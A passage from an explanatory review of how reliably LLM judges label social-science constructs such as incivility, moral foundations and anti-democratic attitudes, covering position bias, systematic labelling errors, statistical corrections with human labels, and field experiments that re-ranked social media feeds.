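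Their construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, if a paper claims that a method "may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim, and deleting "may" strengthens it. Moving a clause or changing the formatting should change neither its scope nor its strength. Three people compared each original with its edited version, without knowing which was which, and the researchers kept an edit only if a majority saw the intended effect.

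Seven LLM judges gave graded scores. The researchers turned these into verdicts using cut-offs chosen so that the judges kept their verdicts on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts on harmless edits but changed only 31.9% on edits that mattered. They changed 44.5% when an edit extended a claim to a new domain, 23.5% when it added an intensifier, and 21% when it removed a hedge.

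The judges may have detected some of the changes not counted in the 31.9%. A judge might raise its score for overclaiming from 3 to 5 after an edit, and its verdict would stay the same with a cut-off of 6. The annotators also had an easier task, since they saw the two versions side by side. But in a feed that demotes posts scoring above a cut-off, the verdict determines what users see.

The design would be easy to apply to social-science constructs, although overclaiming in science is not one. If a codebook counts name-calling as uncivil only when it targets a person, a designer could compare a judge's verdicts on "your budget is a joke" and "you are a joke", then reword each post without changing its target. A judge that labels both posts uncivil, or neither, isn't applying the rule about targets.

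### Judges that repeat themselves but depend on order

The category-order test was the only one of Halterman and Keith's first four tests that every model failed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for a similar weakness in newer models. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 LLM judges. In most of these, the judge chose the better of two answers to a question. They showed each pair in both orders and repeated many of the judgements. The judges were rating answer quality, so the results bear only indirectly on constructs like incivility.

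| Judge | Agreement with its own earlier verdicts (alpha) | Position bias | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers, MT-Bench | The same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Position bias is how far the win rate of the answer shown first is from 50% when each pair is judged in both orders. Excluding ties, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time. It was also the most repeatable judge in the study, which is compatible with this bias because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

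Order doesn't affect all LLM judges this much. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) had almost no position bias, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro is from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the reasoning that models do before answering, so judges with full reasoning might do better or worse. A designer who asks a judge which of two posts is more hostile can easily check for position bias by asking again with the posts reversed. If the judge labels one post at a time, the equivalent check is to reorder the categories or examples in the prompt.

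The study's agreement figures need more care. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of only 0.511. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. With the chance level of one third that Norman and colleagues give, agreement of 0.849 would produce a kappa of

$$\frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.77$$

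The kappa of 0.511 therefore probably includes the ties too. If so, the two figures differ both because kappa corrects for chance and because they count different comparisons, so the gap between them doesn't show how much raw agreement exaggerates.

A high score on this benchmark would also be weak evidence that a judge recognizes quality. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface form reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes.

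### When the wording of the question reverses the error

Moral foundations are a harder test for a judge, since even trained annotators have to infer a lot to label them. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) brings together three studies in which LLMs labelled texts for these foundations. In the first (Rathje et al., 2024), GPT-4 answered a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation and found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had labelled "authority". In the second (Bulla et al., 2025), the model chose which foundations applied from the full list. According to Pita, it used "authority" far too often, and human coders agreed with only 13% to 19% of its authority labels.

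The contrast is less clean than it looks, because it compares two different studies. The two figures also measure different things. The 15% is *recall*, the share of human-labelled cases that the model found, while the 13% to 19% is *precision*, the share of the model's labels that the humans shared. How often the model uses a label, relative to the humans, depends on both:

$$\frac{\text{model's labels}}{\text{human labels}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

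A model with a precision of 0.15 for "authority" overuses the label only if its recall is above 0.15. Precision or recall alone therefore doesn't show whether the model used the label too often or too rarely.

The third study, by Abdurahman and colleagues (2024), gives better evidence because the comments stayed the same when the prompt changed. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model used the label "authority" 96% more often than the human coders did. With examples, it used the label 38% less often than they did.

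Labels for "care" were stable across the three studies. Pita takes this as evidence that the reversals for "authority" don't come from random noise or a difficult task. He concludes that a model whose errors reverse with the wording isn't measuring the construct. Random noise seems unlikely, but difficulty is harder to rule out. In Bulla and colleagues' study, the best human annotator's F1 against the other coders was 0.87 for care but 0.67 for authority, so people found authority harder too. The best LLM's F1 for authority was only 0.25.

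The reversals could also come from a changed threshold. With one wording, a model might label a comment "authority" if it contains any hint of respect for tradition, and with another it might require an explicit call to obey. Researchers could test this by having the model score how strongly each comment expresses authority under both wordings. Similar rankings would point to a changed threshold, while different rankings would suggest that the model was applying a different concept of authority. The three studies date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may be more consistent.

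### Splitting a construct into smaller questions

Pita proposes a remedy called *grain calibration*. The researcher splits a construct into the components that its theory requires and turns each component into a yes-or-no question. The model must quote the words that justify each "yes". A stated rule then combines the answers into a label. For the construct of care, Pita asks whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether a sentient being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance towards the suffering.

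| Invented post | Refers to suffering? | Welfare at stake? | Stance? | Care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This queue is killing me. | Yes ("killing me") | No | No | No |
| Three dogs died in Tuesday's kennel fire. | Yes ("died") | Yes ("Three dogs died") | No | No |
| Three dogs burned to death, and the owner should be ashamed. | Yes ("burned to death") | Yes ("Three dogs burned to death") | Yes ("should be ashamed") | Yes |

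A judge that relied on words about death would label all three posts "care". With separate answers, the researcher can see that the first post fails on welfare and the second on stance.

For a label that is either present or absent, Pita suggests fitting the rule to human labels by logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 w + b_3 e$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the post expresses care, and $s$, $w$ and $e$ are 1 or 0 for the answers about suffering, welfare and stance. The weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ show how much each answer contributes. If nearly all the weight falls on $s$, the rule amounts to a search for words about suffering. The researcher then rewrites the questions and refits the rule until the weights make sense under the theory.

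Pita's paper contains no original data and leaves a full demonstration, on moral foundations, to a later paper. The closest evidence is a study of speed dates by Matz and colleagues (2026), in which splitting the task into components after the fact roughly doubled the variance that a model's predictions explained. This is encouraging, but the components came from the data rather than from a theory.

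The weights may be harder to interpret than Pita suggests. If almost every post about suffering in a sample also takes a stance, the stance question may get a weight near zero even though the theory requires a stance. A low weight could also mean that the model answers the question badly, or that the human coders ignored stance when they labeled the posts. Pita recognizes this last possibility but presents the idea that the method could test human coders as a hypothesis.

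The model may also quote words it didn't rely on, having reached its answer some other way and then found a phrase that fits. Researchers could check this by deleting or rewriting the quoted words, as Chen and colleagues did with whole claims, and seeing whether the answer changes.

The way a construct is split also has to follow the theory, because a set of vocabulary checks still tests word choice instead of the construct. Pita criticizes how Hou and colleagues (2024) coded students' comments on a text. To decide whether a student had made an original argument, their prompt had the model look for words such as "think" and "believe". Comparing the comment with the source text would be a better test, but giving the model that text lowered its accuracy.

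### What published studies check

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed how social scientists check LLM labels. They searched eight leading journals from 2022 to September 2025 and found 27 papers that used LLMs to measure a social concept. These papers included 50 measurement tasks, all but three of which involved labelling or coding data.

For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept, with no definition. In one task, they asked whether a post was offensive without explaining what counted as offensive. Only four tasks had a prompt with a detailed definition that specified what to include and exclude.

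Researchers usually checked the model by comparing its labels with a reference standard. They did this for 39 tasks by the count in the text, or 38 by the count in a figure. They reported no validation for eight tasks. When they did validate, they usually used only one kind of evidence. For eight tasks the reference standard was the output of an off-the-shelf program, and for six of those nobody had shown that the program worked on the task. One paper had human labels for 50 of its 68,000 posts. If a construct occurs in 2% of posts, a sample of 50 would contain about one example.

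Desai and colleagues recommend other checks, including one for discriminant validity, which tests whether a measure picks up a related concept instead of the intended one. For example, if a model labels survey answers for worries about neighbourhood safety, researchers could test it on answers that are negative about the neighbourhood but don't mention safety. If the model labels these as safety worries, it is responding to negative feeling rather than to concern about safety.

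The review has no independent labels from which to calculate agreement on its own coding, because two people each coded about half of the papers and one then reviewed the other's work. Small errors in the counts wouldn't change the overall pattern, though. Journals may also have become stricter since 2025.

Desai and colleagues want researchers to write a precise definition mainly so that they can check the model's labels against it. They don't think every prompt needs one, because a longer definition can sometimes make the labels worse. On this view, a model can rely on the construct's name alone if it labels texts correctly. That seems reasonable for a fixed archive of speeches, where researchers can check a good sample of the texts they will analyse. It's riskier for a social media feed, because users can change how they write once they learn what gets demoted, and a shortcut that worked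 on last year's posts may stop working.

### Would human coders pass these tests?

People use shortcuts too, and researchers rarely test them in these ways. In Matz and colleagues' study, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. The model's judgments correlated with the human raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of judgments correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. Both the model and the people treated negative words as signs of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts. The task was prediction rather than coding, but it shows that agreement between a model and human raters can come from a shared mistake.

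Some of the tests would be unfair to people as well as to models. A coder who had to write "assassination" for every riot would probably make mistakes even if she understood the codebook perfectly. Sensible coders may also depart from a badly written rule on purpose, as the two who rated posts for undemocratic practices seem to have done. A strict test would count this as a failure to follow the definition. Before using such tests, a designer needs to be sure that the codebook's wording matches the intended definitions.

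Chen and colleagues' results can't show whether people would do better than LLM judges. The researchers discarded edits whose effect most annotators did not recognize, which left 246 of the 288 edits meant to change a claim. The majority of annotators was therefore right about every edit used to test the judges.

Desai and colleagues also found vague definitions in codebooks for human coders, but they think vagueness may be a greater threat with LLMs. Human coders may share an understanding of a vague word from their training and meetings, but nobody can trace where a model's reading of it comes from. A single judge that labels every post also applies the same shortcut to all of them, whereas several coders' different habits show up as disagreement.

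A fair comparison would give trained coders and LLM judges the same tests. Researchers could randomly assign coders to versions of a codebook that list the categories in different orders or give them generic names. They could also put a post and its edited version in batches a week apart, so that coders wouldn't notice the pair. If reordering the categories changed 5% of a judge's labels and 8% of the coders', the judge's sensitivity to order would be a poor reason to prefer the coders.

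## Systematic errors in LLM labels and their effect on conclusions

An LLM judge that mislabels many posts can still accurately estimate how much of a feed is uncivil if its mistakes cancel out. Suppose a platform compares incivility in two groups of users, each of which wrote 1,000 posts, 200 of them uncivil. The judge catches 80% of the uncivil posts in both groups, but wrongly flags 5% of the civil posts in group A and 15% in group B, perhaps because it associates group B's slang with insults.

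| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil posts caught | 160 | 160 |
| Uncivil posts missed | 40 | 40 |
| Civil posts wrongly flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Share reported as uncivil | 20% | 28% |

The judge labels 88% of the 2,000 posts correctly. In group A, the missed posts and the false alarms cancel out, so the reported share is right. In group B they don't, and the platform would conclude that group B is less civil although the two groups behave identically. The difference is also highly statistically significant, and labelling more posts would make it look more certain.

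A less accurate judge could give a better answer. If it caught 70% of uncivil posts and wrongly flagged 15% of civil ones in both groups, it would be right about only 82% of posts, but it would report 26% for each group. The level is wrong and the comparison is right. In general, the reported share is

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true share, $s$ is the share of uncivil posts that the judge catches and $f$ is the share of civil posts that it wrongly flags. If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, a real difference shrinks to $s - f$ times its true size, here 0.55, but the judge doesn't create a difference where none exists. If they vary between groups, the judge can create a difference, hide one or reverse it. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that such errors can bias results even when more than 90% of the labels are correct.

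Checking only the items a model flagged can miss systematic errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used an LLM to identify remote jobs in LinkedIn postings and compared their pay with that of other jobs. The model passed a precision check, which looks only at the jobs labelled remote. But it tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small.

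### Errors that follow the speaker or the country

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, tested whether LLMs make uneven errors when coding interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had hand-coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. The researchers focused on 19 codes, such as religious aspirations and low educational ambitions. They gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 detailed instructions and four worked examples for each code. They also trained small supervised models on the sociologists' labels.

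They then tested whether each model's errors were related to the speaker's refugee status, gender, education and other characteristics. For the supervised models, they found a relationship in one of the 19 codes, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. For the LLMs, they found strong evidence of a relationship in many of the codes.

GPT-3.5 matched the sociologists on about 91% of labels, but its errors changed the findings. The sociologists' labels showed refugees expressing low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts, with no significant difference by the eldest child's sex. GPT-3.5's labels showed no significant difference between refugees and hosts, but showed parents expressing low ambitions significantly more often when the eldest child was a boy.

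The comparison favours the supervised models, because they learned from the same sociologists whose labels served as the standard. If the sociologists read refugees' answers more pessimistically than hosts' answers, a supervised model would learn to do the same, and the test would count this as correct. The LLMs are also several generations old, and they worked from machine translations into English. A current model might make far fewer such errors, and anyone with some human labels and some information about the speakers can repeat the test on one.

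An LLM's labels can also be biased in the same direction on nearly every case. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 rate 171 countries for 2023 on 53 of V-Dem's indicators, using the wording V-Dem gives its experts. The models received no documents, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
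|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with V-Dem's scores | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Average difference from V-Dem's scores, in scale points | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Countries rated in the model's usual direction | About 80% too low | 97% too high |

"Too low" and "too high" here mean relative to the experts' scores, which may themselves be biased. A correlation can't reveal that scores are consistently too low or too high, because adding half a point to every country's score leaves the correlation unchanged. Both models' scores were close to the experts' for countries where the experts agreed with each other, and differed most where the experts disagreed, so the models were least helpful for the countries that are hardest to rate.

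### How often the choice of model changes a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often LLM labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and with labels from 18 LLMs, using at least five prompts per task. A conclusion counted as wrong if the LLM labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, or missed or reversed a difference the human labels showed.

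| Source of labels | False difference, when there was none | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the error rate for hypotheses with no real difference between groups and the error rate for those with one. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, but its labels produced false differences in 26% of cases, far above the 5% that a significance test is supposed to allow. Random labels rarely produced false differences, because errors that are equally common in both groups tend to hide differences. GPT-4o's higher rate suggests that its errors were often more common in one group than the other. For several models and tasks, LLM labels also led to more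 wrong conclusions than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors.

Good labels gave limited protection against wrong conclusions, which still occurred half the time in one task where the labels had an F1 score of 0.93. Agreement among human coders also didn't predict which tasks were prone to wrong conclusions. But Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. As a result, many tasks had perfect agreement, and there was little variation in agreement with which to test this.

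In the headline rates, a result that moves from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 counts as a changed conclusion, even though the estimate has barely moved. Error rates were highest near the significance threshold, where false differences approached 70%, but they remained substantial far from it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may well have lower error rates.

A researcher who wants a particular result can often get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. These figures are high partly because each hypothesis was tested with about 90 or more combinations, and a single wrong result was enough to count. But a reader who sees only the published combination can't tell how many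 the researcher tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

### When one model replaces many raters

Suppose one of ten coders treats harmless sarcasm as incivility and so flags an extra 50 of every 1,000 posts they label. If the coders split the posts equally, this habit raises the reported share of uncivil posts by half a percentage point. If a single LLM judge with the same habit labels every post, the share rises by five points, because there are no other coders' labels to dilute the error.

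Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote helps very little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had LLM judges choose the better of two AI answers and measured how strongly the errors in repeated votes were correlated. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. When votes have an error correlation of $\rho$, an average of $n$ of them removes about as much random error as

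$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent ones. At 0.70 they are worth 1.32, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.43. The smallest Qwen3 model chose correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Mixing models from different companies helps more in some cases than in others. Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. In Nakamura and colleagues' comparisons, models often agreed with each other more than people did, though shared errors are only one possible reason. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 leaned in opposite directions when rating democracy, and averaging their scores reduced the gap with V-Dem's experts to about 0.1 points. This was partly luck, because two pessimistic models would have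 produced a pessimistic average. Weidmann and colleagues point out that researchers have to measure each model's lean before they can choose models that balance each other.

A change of model can also be mistaken for a change in the world. Suppose groups A and B are the same users' posts from January and February, and an update in between raised the judge's rate of false flags from 5% to 15%. The platform would report that incivility had risen from 20% to 28%, although nobody's behaviour had changed. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that choosing a model means choosing its pattern of errors, so an estimate depends partly on which model produced it. In the democracy ratings, switching from GPT-4o one year to Llama 3.1 the next would raise the world's average score by about 0.78 points.

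There is less evidence about successive versions of the same model. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring releases in the MiniMax series and found no statistically reliable change in accuracy, with differences of at most 2.2 percentage points. But a new version could correct 40 labels and introduce 40 new errors without changing its overall accuracy. If the new errors were all in one group, a comparison between groups would still shift. Before switching, a designer can have both versions label the same posts, then compare label rates for each group as well as overall accuracy.

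### Correcting an estimate with human labels

If trained coders label a random sample of the posts, researchers can estimate how far the judge's figure is off and subtract the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general version of this in 2023 and called it *prediction-powered inference*. For a simple share, the calculation is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}}(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

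Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the judge's label for post $i$ (1 for uncivil, 0 for civil), $Y_i$ is the coders' label, $N$ is the number of posts and $n$ is the size of the sample.

For group B, the steps are as follows:

1. The judge labels all 1,000 posts and flags 28%.
2. Coders label a random 200 without seeing the judge's labels. If the sample mirrors the group, they find 24 posts that the judge wrongly flagged and 8 that it missed.
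3. The average error is (8 − 24)/200, or −8 percentage points.
4. The corrected share is 28% − 8% = 20%.

In group A, the same procedure finds 8 wrongly flagged posts and 8 missed ones, so the estimate stays at 20% and the false difference disappears. Real samples won't match their groups this exactly, but the corrected estimate is right on average.

Egami and colleagues' *design-based supervised learning*, also from 2023, applies the correction to each text, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. In its simplest form, each post receives a pseudo-label:

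$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

$S_i$ is 1 if coders read the post and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that they would read it, here 0.2. Posts outside the sample keep the judge's label, as do sampled posts that the judge labelled correctly. A sampled post that the judge wrongly flagged gets 1 − 1/0.2 = −4, and one that it missed gets 0 + 1/0.2 = 5. Dividing by 0.2 makes each correction five times as large, because each sampled mistake represents itself and four similar mistakes in unread posts. Across group B, the pseudo-labels add up to 280 − (24 × 5) + (8 × 5) = 200, which again gives 20%.

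Baumann and colleagues explain that this method works however biased the LLM labels are, provided that researchers know each text's probability of selection and that it is never zero. Coders can therefore read a larger share of the difficult posts, as long as the calculation accounts for it. They can't read only the posts that the judge flagged, because the sample would then exclude every post it missed. Farahat's audit sampled both jobs labelled remote and jobs not labelled remote, and this corrected the estimated pay gap.

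The correction removes bias, but it may add little precision unless the judge is fairly accurate. In a large archive with group B's error rates, a corrected estimate using 200 human labels would have a 95% margin of about ±5.4 percentage points, compared with about ±5.5 points for the human labels alone. With group A's error rates, the corrected estimate's margin would fall to about ±3.9 points.

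This helps to explain what Baumann and colleagues found when they tested the corrections. Design-based supervised learning and a related method produced far fewer false differences, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real ones, than an uncorrected mixture of human and LLM labels. Analysing 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time and did better on average than any method that used LLM labels. They also report that as few as 100 human labels kept false differences to around 10%, but that is a weaker recommendation, since a sample of 100 rarely shows a significant difference of any kind.

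These corrections also treat the coders' labels as the truth. If the coders all overlook politely worded contempt, the corrected estimate will leave it out too. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes using several imperfect sets of labels instead. This avoids trusting one set of coders, but it still assumes that each text has a true label.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

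Nakamura and colleagues drop that assumption for texts that the codebook leaves ambiguous. They report a range, rather than a single figure, to cover every defensible reading of those texts.

Suppose a judge codes 300 of 1,000 posts as positive. Reviewers decide that 200 of the posts are ambiguous, including 80 that the judge coded as positive. That leaves 300 − 80 = 220 clear positives. If none of the ambiguous posts count as positive, the positive share is 220/1,000, or 22%. If they all count, it is (220 + 200)/1,000, or 42%. The judge's figure of 30% lies inside this range, but it depends on 200 decisions that the codebook doesn't justify.

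The calculation assumes that the labels on clear posts are correct, though Nakamura and colleagues also give a version that corrects errors in them. Researchers review only a random sample of posts for ambiguity, use disagreement between several LLMs to guess which of the other posts are ambiguous, and correct those guesses with the same weighting that produced the pseudo-labels above. Reviewers who are unsure whether a post is ambiguous should mark it as ambiguous, because wrongly marking a clear post only widens the range, whereas missing an ambiguous one can make the range too narrow.

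Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. The original argument was that permanent members of the Security Council gain from this framing because it moves the issue to a body they control, while small island states may resist it. The three researchers reviewed 200 speech segments and classed 24 as ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not indicate that the Security Council should deal with it. Seven LLMs then labelled all 4,525 segments.

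Analysing the LLM labels directly and correcting them with human labels both gave fairly precise estimates. The bounds, however, showed that different defensible labels for the ambiguous segments could even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. An ambiguity rate of only 12% was enough, because the method uses the combinations of labels that shift the estimate the most. For example, to find the lowest possible estimate for island states, it gives each ambiguous segment whichever label lowers that estimate.

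Such extreme combinations can occur because one codebook rule can settle many segments at once, whereas a reader who settled each segment separately would rarely make every decision in the same direction. For example, a rule that a threat to survival is enough without any mention of the Security Council would make every segment of that kind positive. A wide range is therefore a good reason to return to the codebook, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend the bounds only for the ambiguity that remains after revision.

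### Correct averages and wrong labels

None of these methods corrects the label on a particular person's post. In group B, the judge wrongly flagged 120 civil posts, and the coders' sample of 200 found 24 of them. The platform can correct those 24, but the other 96 stay mislabeled even though the corrected share of 20% is accurate. The pseudo-labels can't be used to rank posts either, since a score of −4 means that the judge wrongly flagged a post and a coder happened to read it, not that the post is exceptionally civil. To reduce wrong demotions, a feed's designers would have to improve the judge or have people read more of the flagged posts.

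## Field experiments that used a construct to rank feeds

A designer might accept some wrongly demoted posts if the ranking as a whole affects readers as intended. Jia, Hancock and colleagues measured that effect by using their labels to rank feeds, showing the feeds to people, and then asking those people how they felt about the other political party.

### From a construct to a ranked feed

Their method has six steps:

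1. Choose a construct that social scientists have already measured, in this case the eight variables for anti-democratic attitudes.
2. Write a codebook and have people apply it, as two of the researchers did with 405 Facebook posts.
3. Turn the codebook into prompts. For each variable, GPT-4 received the name, the definition, the features to look for and the rule for converting features into a rating. The researchers adjusted the prompts on 205 of the posts and kept the other 200 for testing.
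4. Add up the eight ratings to give each post a score from 8 to 24.
5. Re-rank the feed so that the posts with the highest scores are at the bottom.
6. Measure the outcome. Readers rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the researchers reversed this rating to measure partisan animosity.

The researchers tested a feed ranked by human labels before they tried GPT-4, and they recommend that companies do the same. This order makes failures easier to diagnose. If a feed works with human labels but not with a model's, the problem is probably the model's labels. If it doesn't work with either, better prompts won't help.

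GPT-4 was prompted to give a rating before explaining it, so the explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached the rating.

### How well GPT-4 reproduced the human labels

On the 200 test posts, GPT-4's total scores agreed with the coders' at an alpha of 0.78. Agreement varied much more across the individual variables. The researchers also ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, an older model.

| Variable | GPT-4, alpha | GPT-4, accuracy | GPT-3.5, alpha |
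|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.81 | 0.905 | 0.69 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.73 | 0.900 | 0.36 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 0.69 | 0.890 | 0.62 |
| Social distance | 0.69 | 0.775 | 0.64 |
| Social distrust | 0.61 | 0.790 | 0.63 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 0.51 | 0.560 | 0.74 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.32 | 0.975 | 0.04 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | −0.09 | 0.725 | 0.00 |
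| Total score | 0.78 | | 0.76 |

The coders gave about 99% of the posts a 1 on each of two variables, undemocratic candidates and undemocratic practices. A program that always answered 1 would therefore have been right about 198 times out of 200 on each. GPT-4 did worse on both variables, with 195 correct answers for candidates (an accuracy of 0.975) and 145 for practices.

GPT-4 made 55 mistakes on practices and only 5 on candidates. Jia, Hancock and colleagues attribute the poor results to how rare the two variables were, but they were equally rare, so rarity can't explain the difference. The codebook's rules are a likelier cause, since name-calling or emotion alone is enough for a 2 on practices but not on candidates. The coders scored only about two posts above 1 on practices, so nearly all of the 55 mistakes must have been on posts they had given a 1. GPT-4 may have been following the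 printed rule on many of them. GPT-3.5 also made more mistakes on practices than on candidates, though the gap was smaller (37 against 23).

Alpha could be negative even if GPT-4 had found both of the rare posts. If it had also wrongly flagged 55 others, alpha would be about −0.09, counting ratings of 2 and 3 together.

This failure is hard to see in the total score because one bad component barely affects it. If each of the 55 mistakes added a point, they raised the average total by less than 0.3. The extra points also probably went to heated posts, which already had high scores from the other variables. Raising a post's score from 14 to 15 barely changes its rank if most of the calm posts score 8 or 9.

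GPT-3.5's totals agreed with the coders' almost as well as GPT-4's did, although GPT-3.5 was far worse than GPT-4 on partisan violence and far better on biased evaluation of facts. Someone who saw only the totals would think the two models were interchangeable.

GPT-4's average error on the total was 1.2 points on a scale with a range of 16. Most posts were near the bottom of that scale. The coders gave a 1 in 79% of their ratings, so the average post was only 1.7 to 3.3 points above the minimum. A program that gave every post the lowest possible total would therefore have been off by the same amount on average. GPT-4 did better than that, but by less than the 16-point range suggests.

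### Effects on readers of a mock feed

In March 2023, Jia, Hancock and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to one of seven conditions. People in six of the conditions read 60 political posts on a website designed to look like a social media feed, and those in the seventh saw no feed. The table leaves out the condition in which the feed had content warnings.

| Condition | Average partisan animosity | Difference from engagement feed | Cohen's d |
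|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement (likes, shares and comments) | 78.7 | | |
| Balanced between left and right | 77.5 | −0.95 | −0.06 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | 74.4 | −4.48 | −0.20 |
| Newest first | 73.6 | −4.82 | −0.23 |
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | 73.3 | −4.97 | −0.25 |
| No feed | 70.1 | −8.07 | −0.40 |

The differences take participants' party into account, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages.

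Downranking reduced animosity by about 5 points compared with the engagement feed, but the newest-first feed, which used no labels, reduced it by almost the same amount. The difference was 0.17 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −4.7 to 4.4, so the labels may have helped by several points or not at all. People who saw no feed had the lowest animosity. One plausible explanation is that the most popular political posts made people colder towards the other party, and that both alternative rankings avoided some of this harm. Jia, Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by engagement may be the main problem, and suggest their method for platforms that want to keep control over what people see.

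The evidence that downranking beat the engagement feed (p = 0.02) is also weaker than it appears. The researchers made 21 comparisons and planned to correct for multiple comparisons, but 0.02 is the p-value an uncorrected test gives.

None of the feeds changed average support for undemocratic practices, but that support was already only 15.6 out of 100, so it had little room to fall.

A second experiment in June 2023, with 558 new participants and three feeds, makes chance a less likely explanation for the effect on animosity. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the feed ranked by human labels and 69.3 with the feed ranked by GPT-4. The last two feeds had nearly the same effect (Cohen's d of −0.27 and −0.25).

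This suggests that designers could replace the human labels with GPT-4's and keep most of the benefit, but it doesn't show that the two sets of labels are equivalent. If the three groups were about the same size, the true difference between the labelled feeds could be almost 5 points in either direction, which is nearly as large as the effect. This experiment also had no newest-first feed. Given the earlier result, a feed that used neither set of labels might have done just as well.

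### A test on people's own feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the same eight variables to real feeds on X. They recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts in their feeds, in batches of about 35, before displaying them. A small classifier picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 then labeled each of these posts yes or no on each of the eight variables, and a post with at least four yeses counted as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" (AAPA).

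The study lasted ten days, and feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. After that, the extension moved AAPA posts far down the feed for some participants. In a parallel experiment, it added AAPA posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's ranking.

| Compared with the control group | Fewer AAPA posts (727 people) | More AAPA posts (529 people) |
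|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AAPA posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

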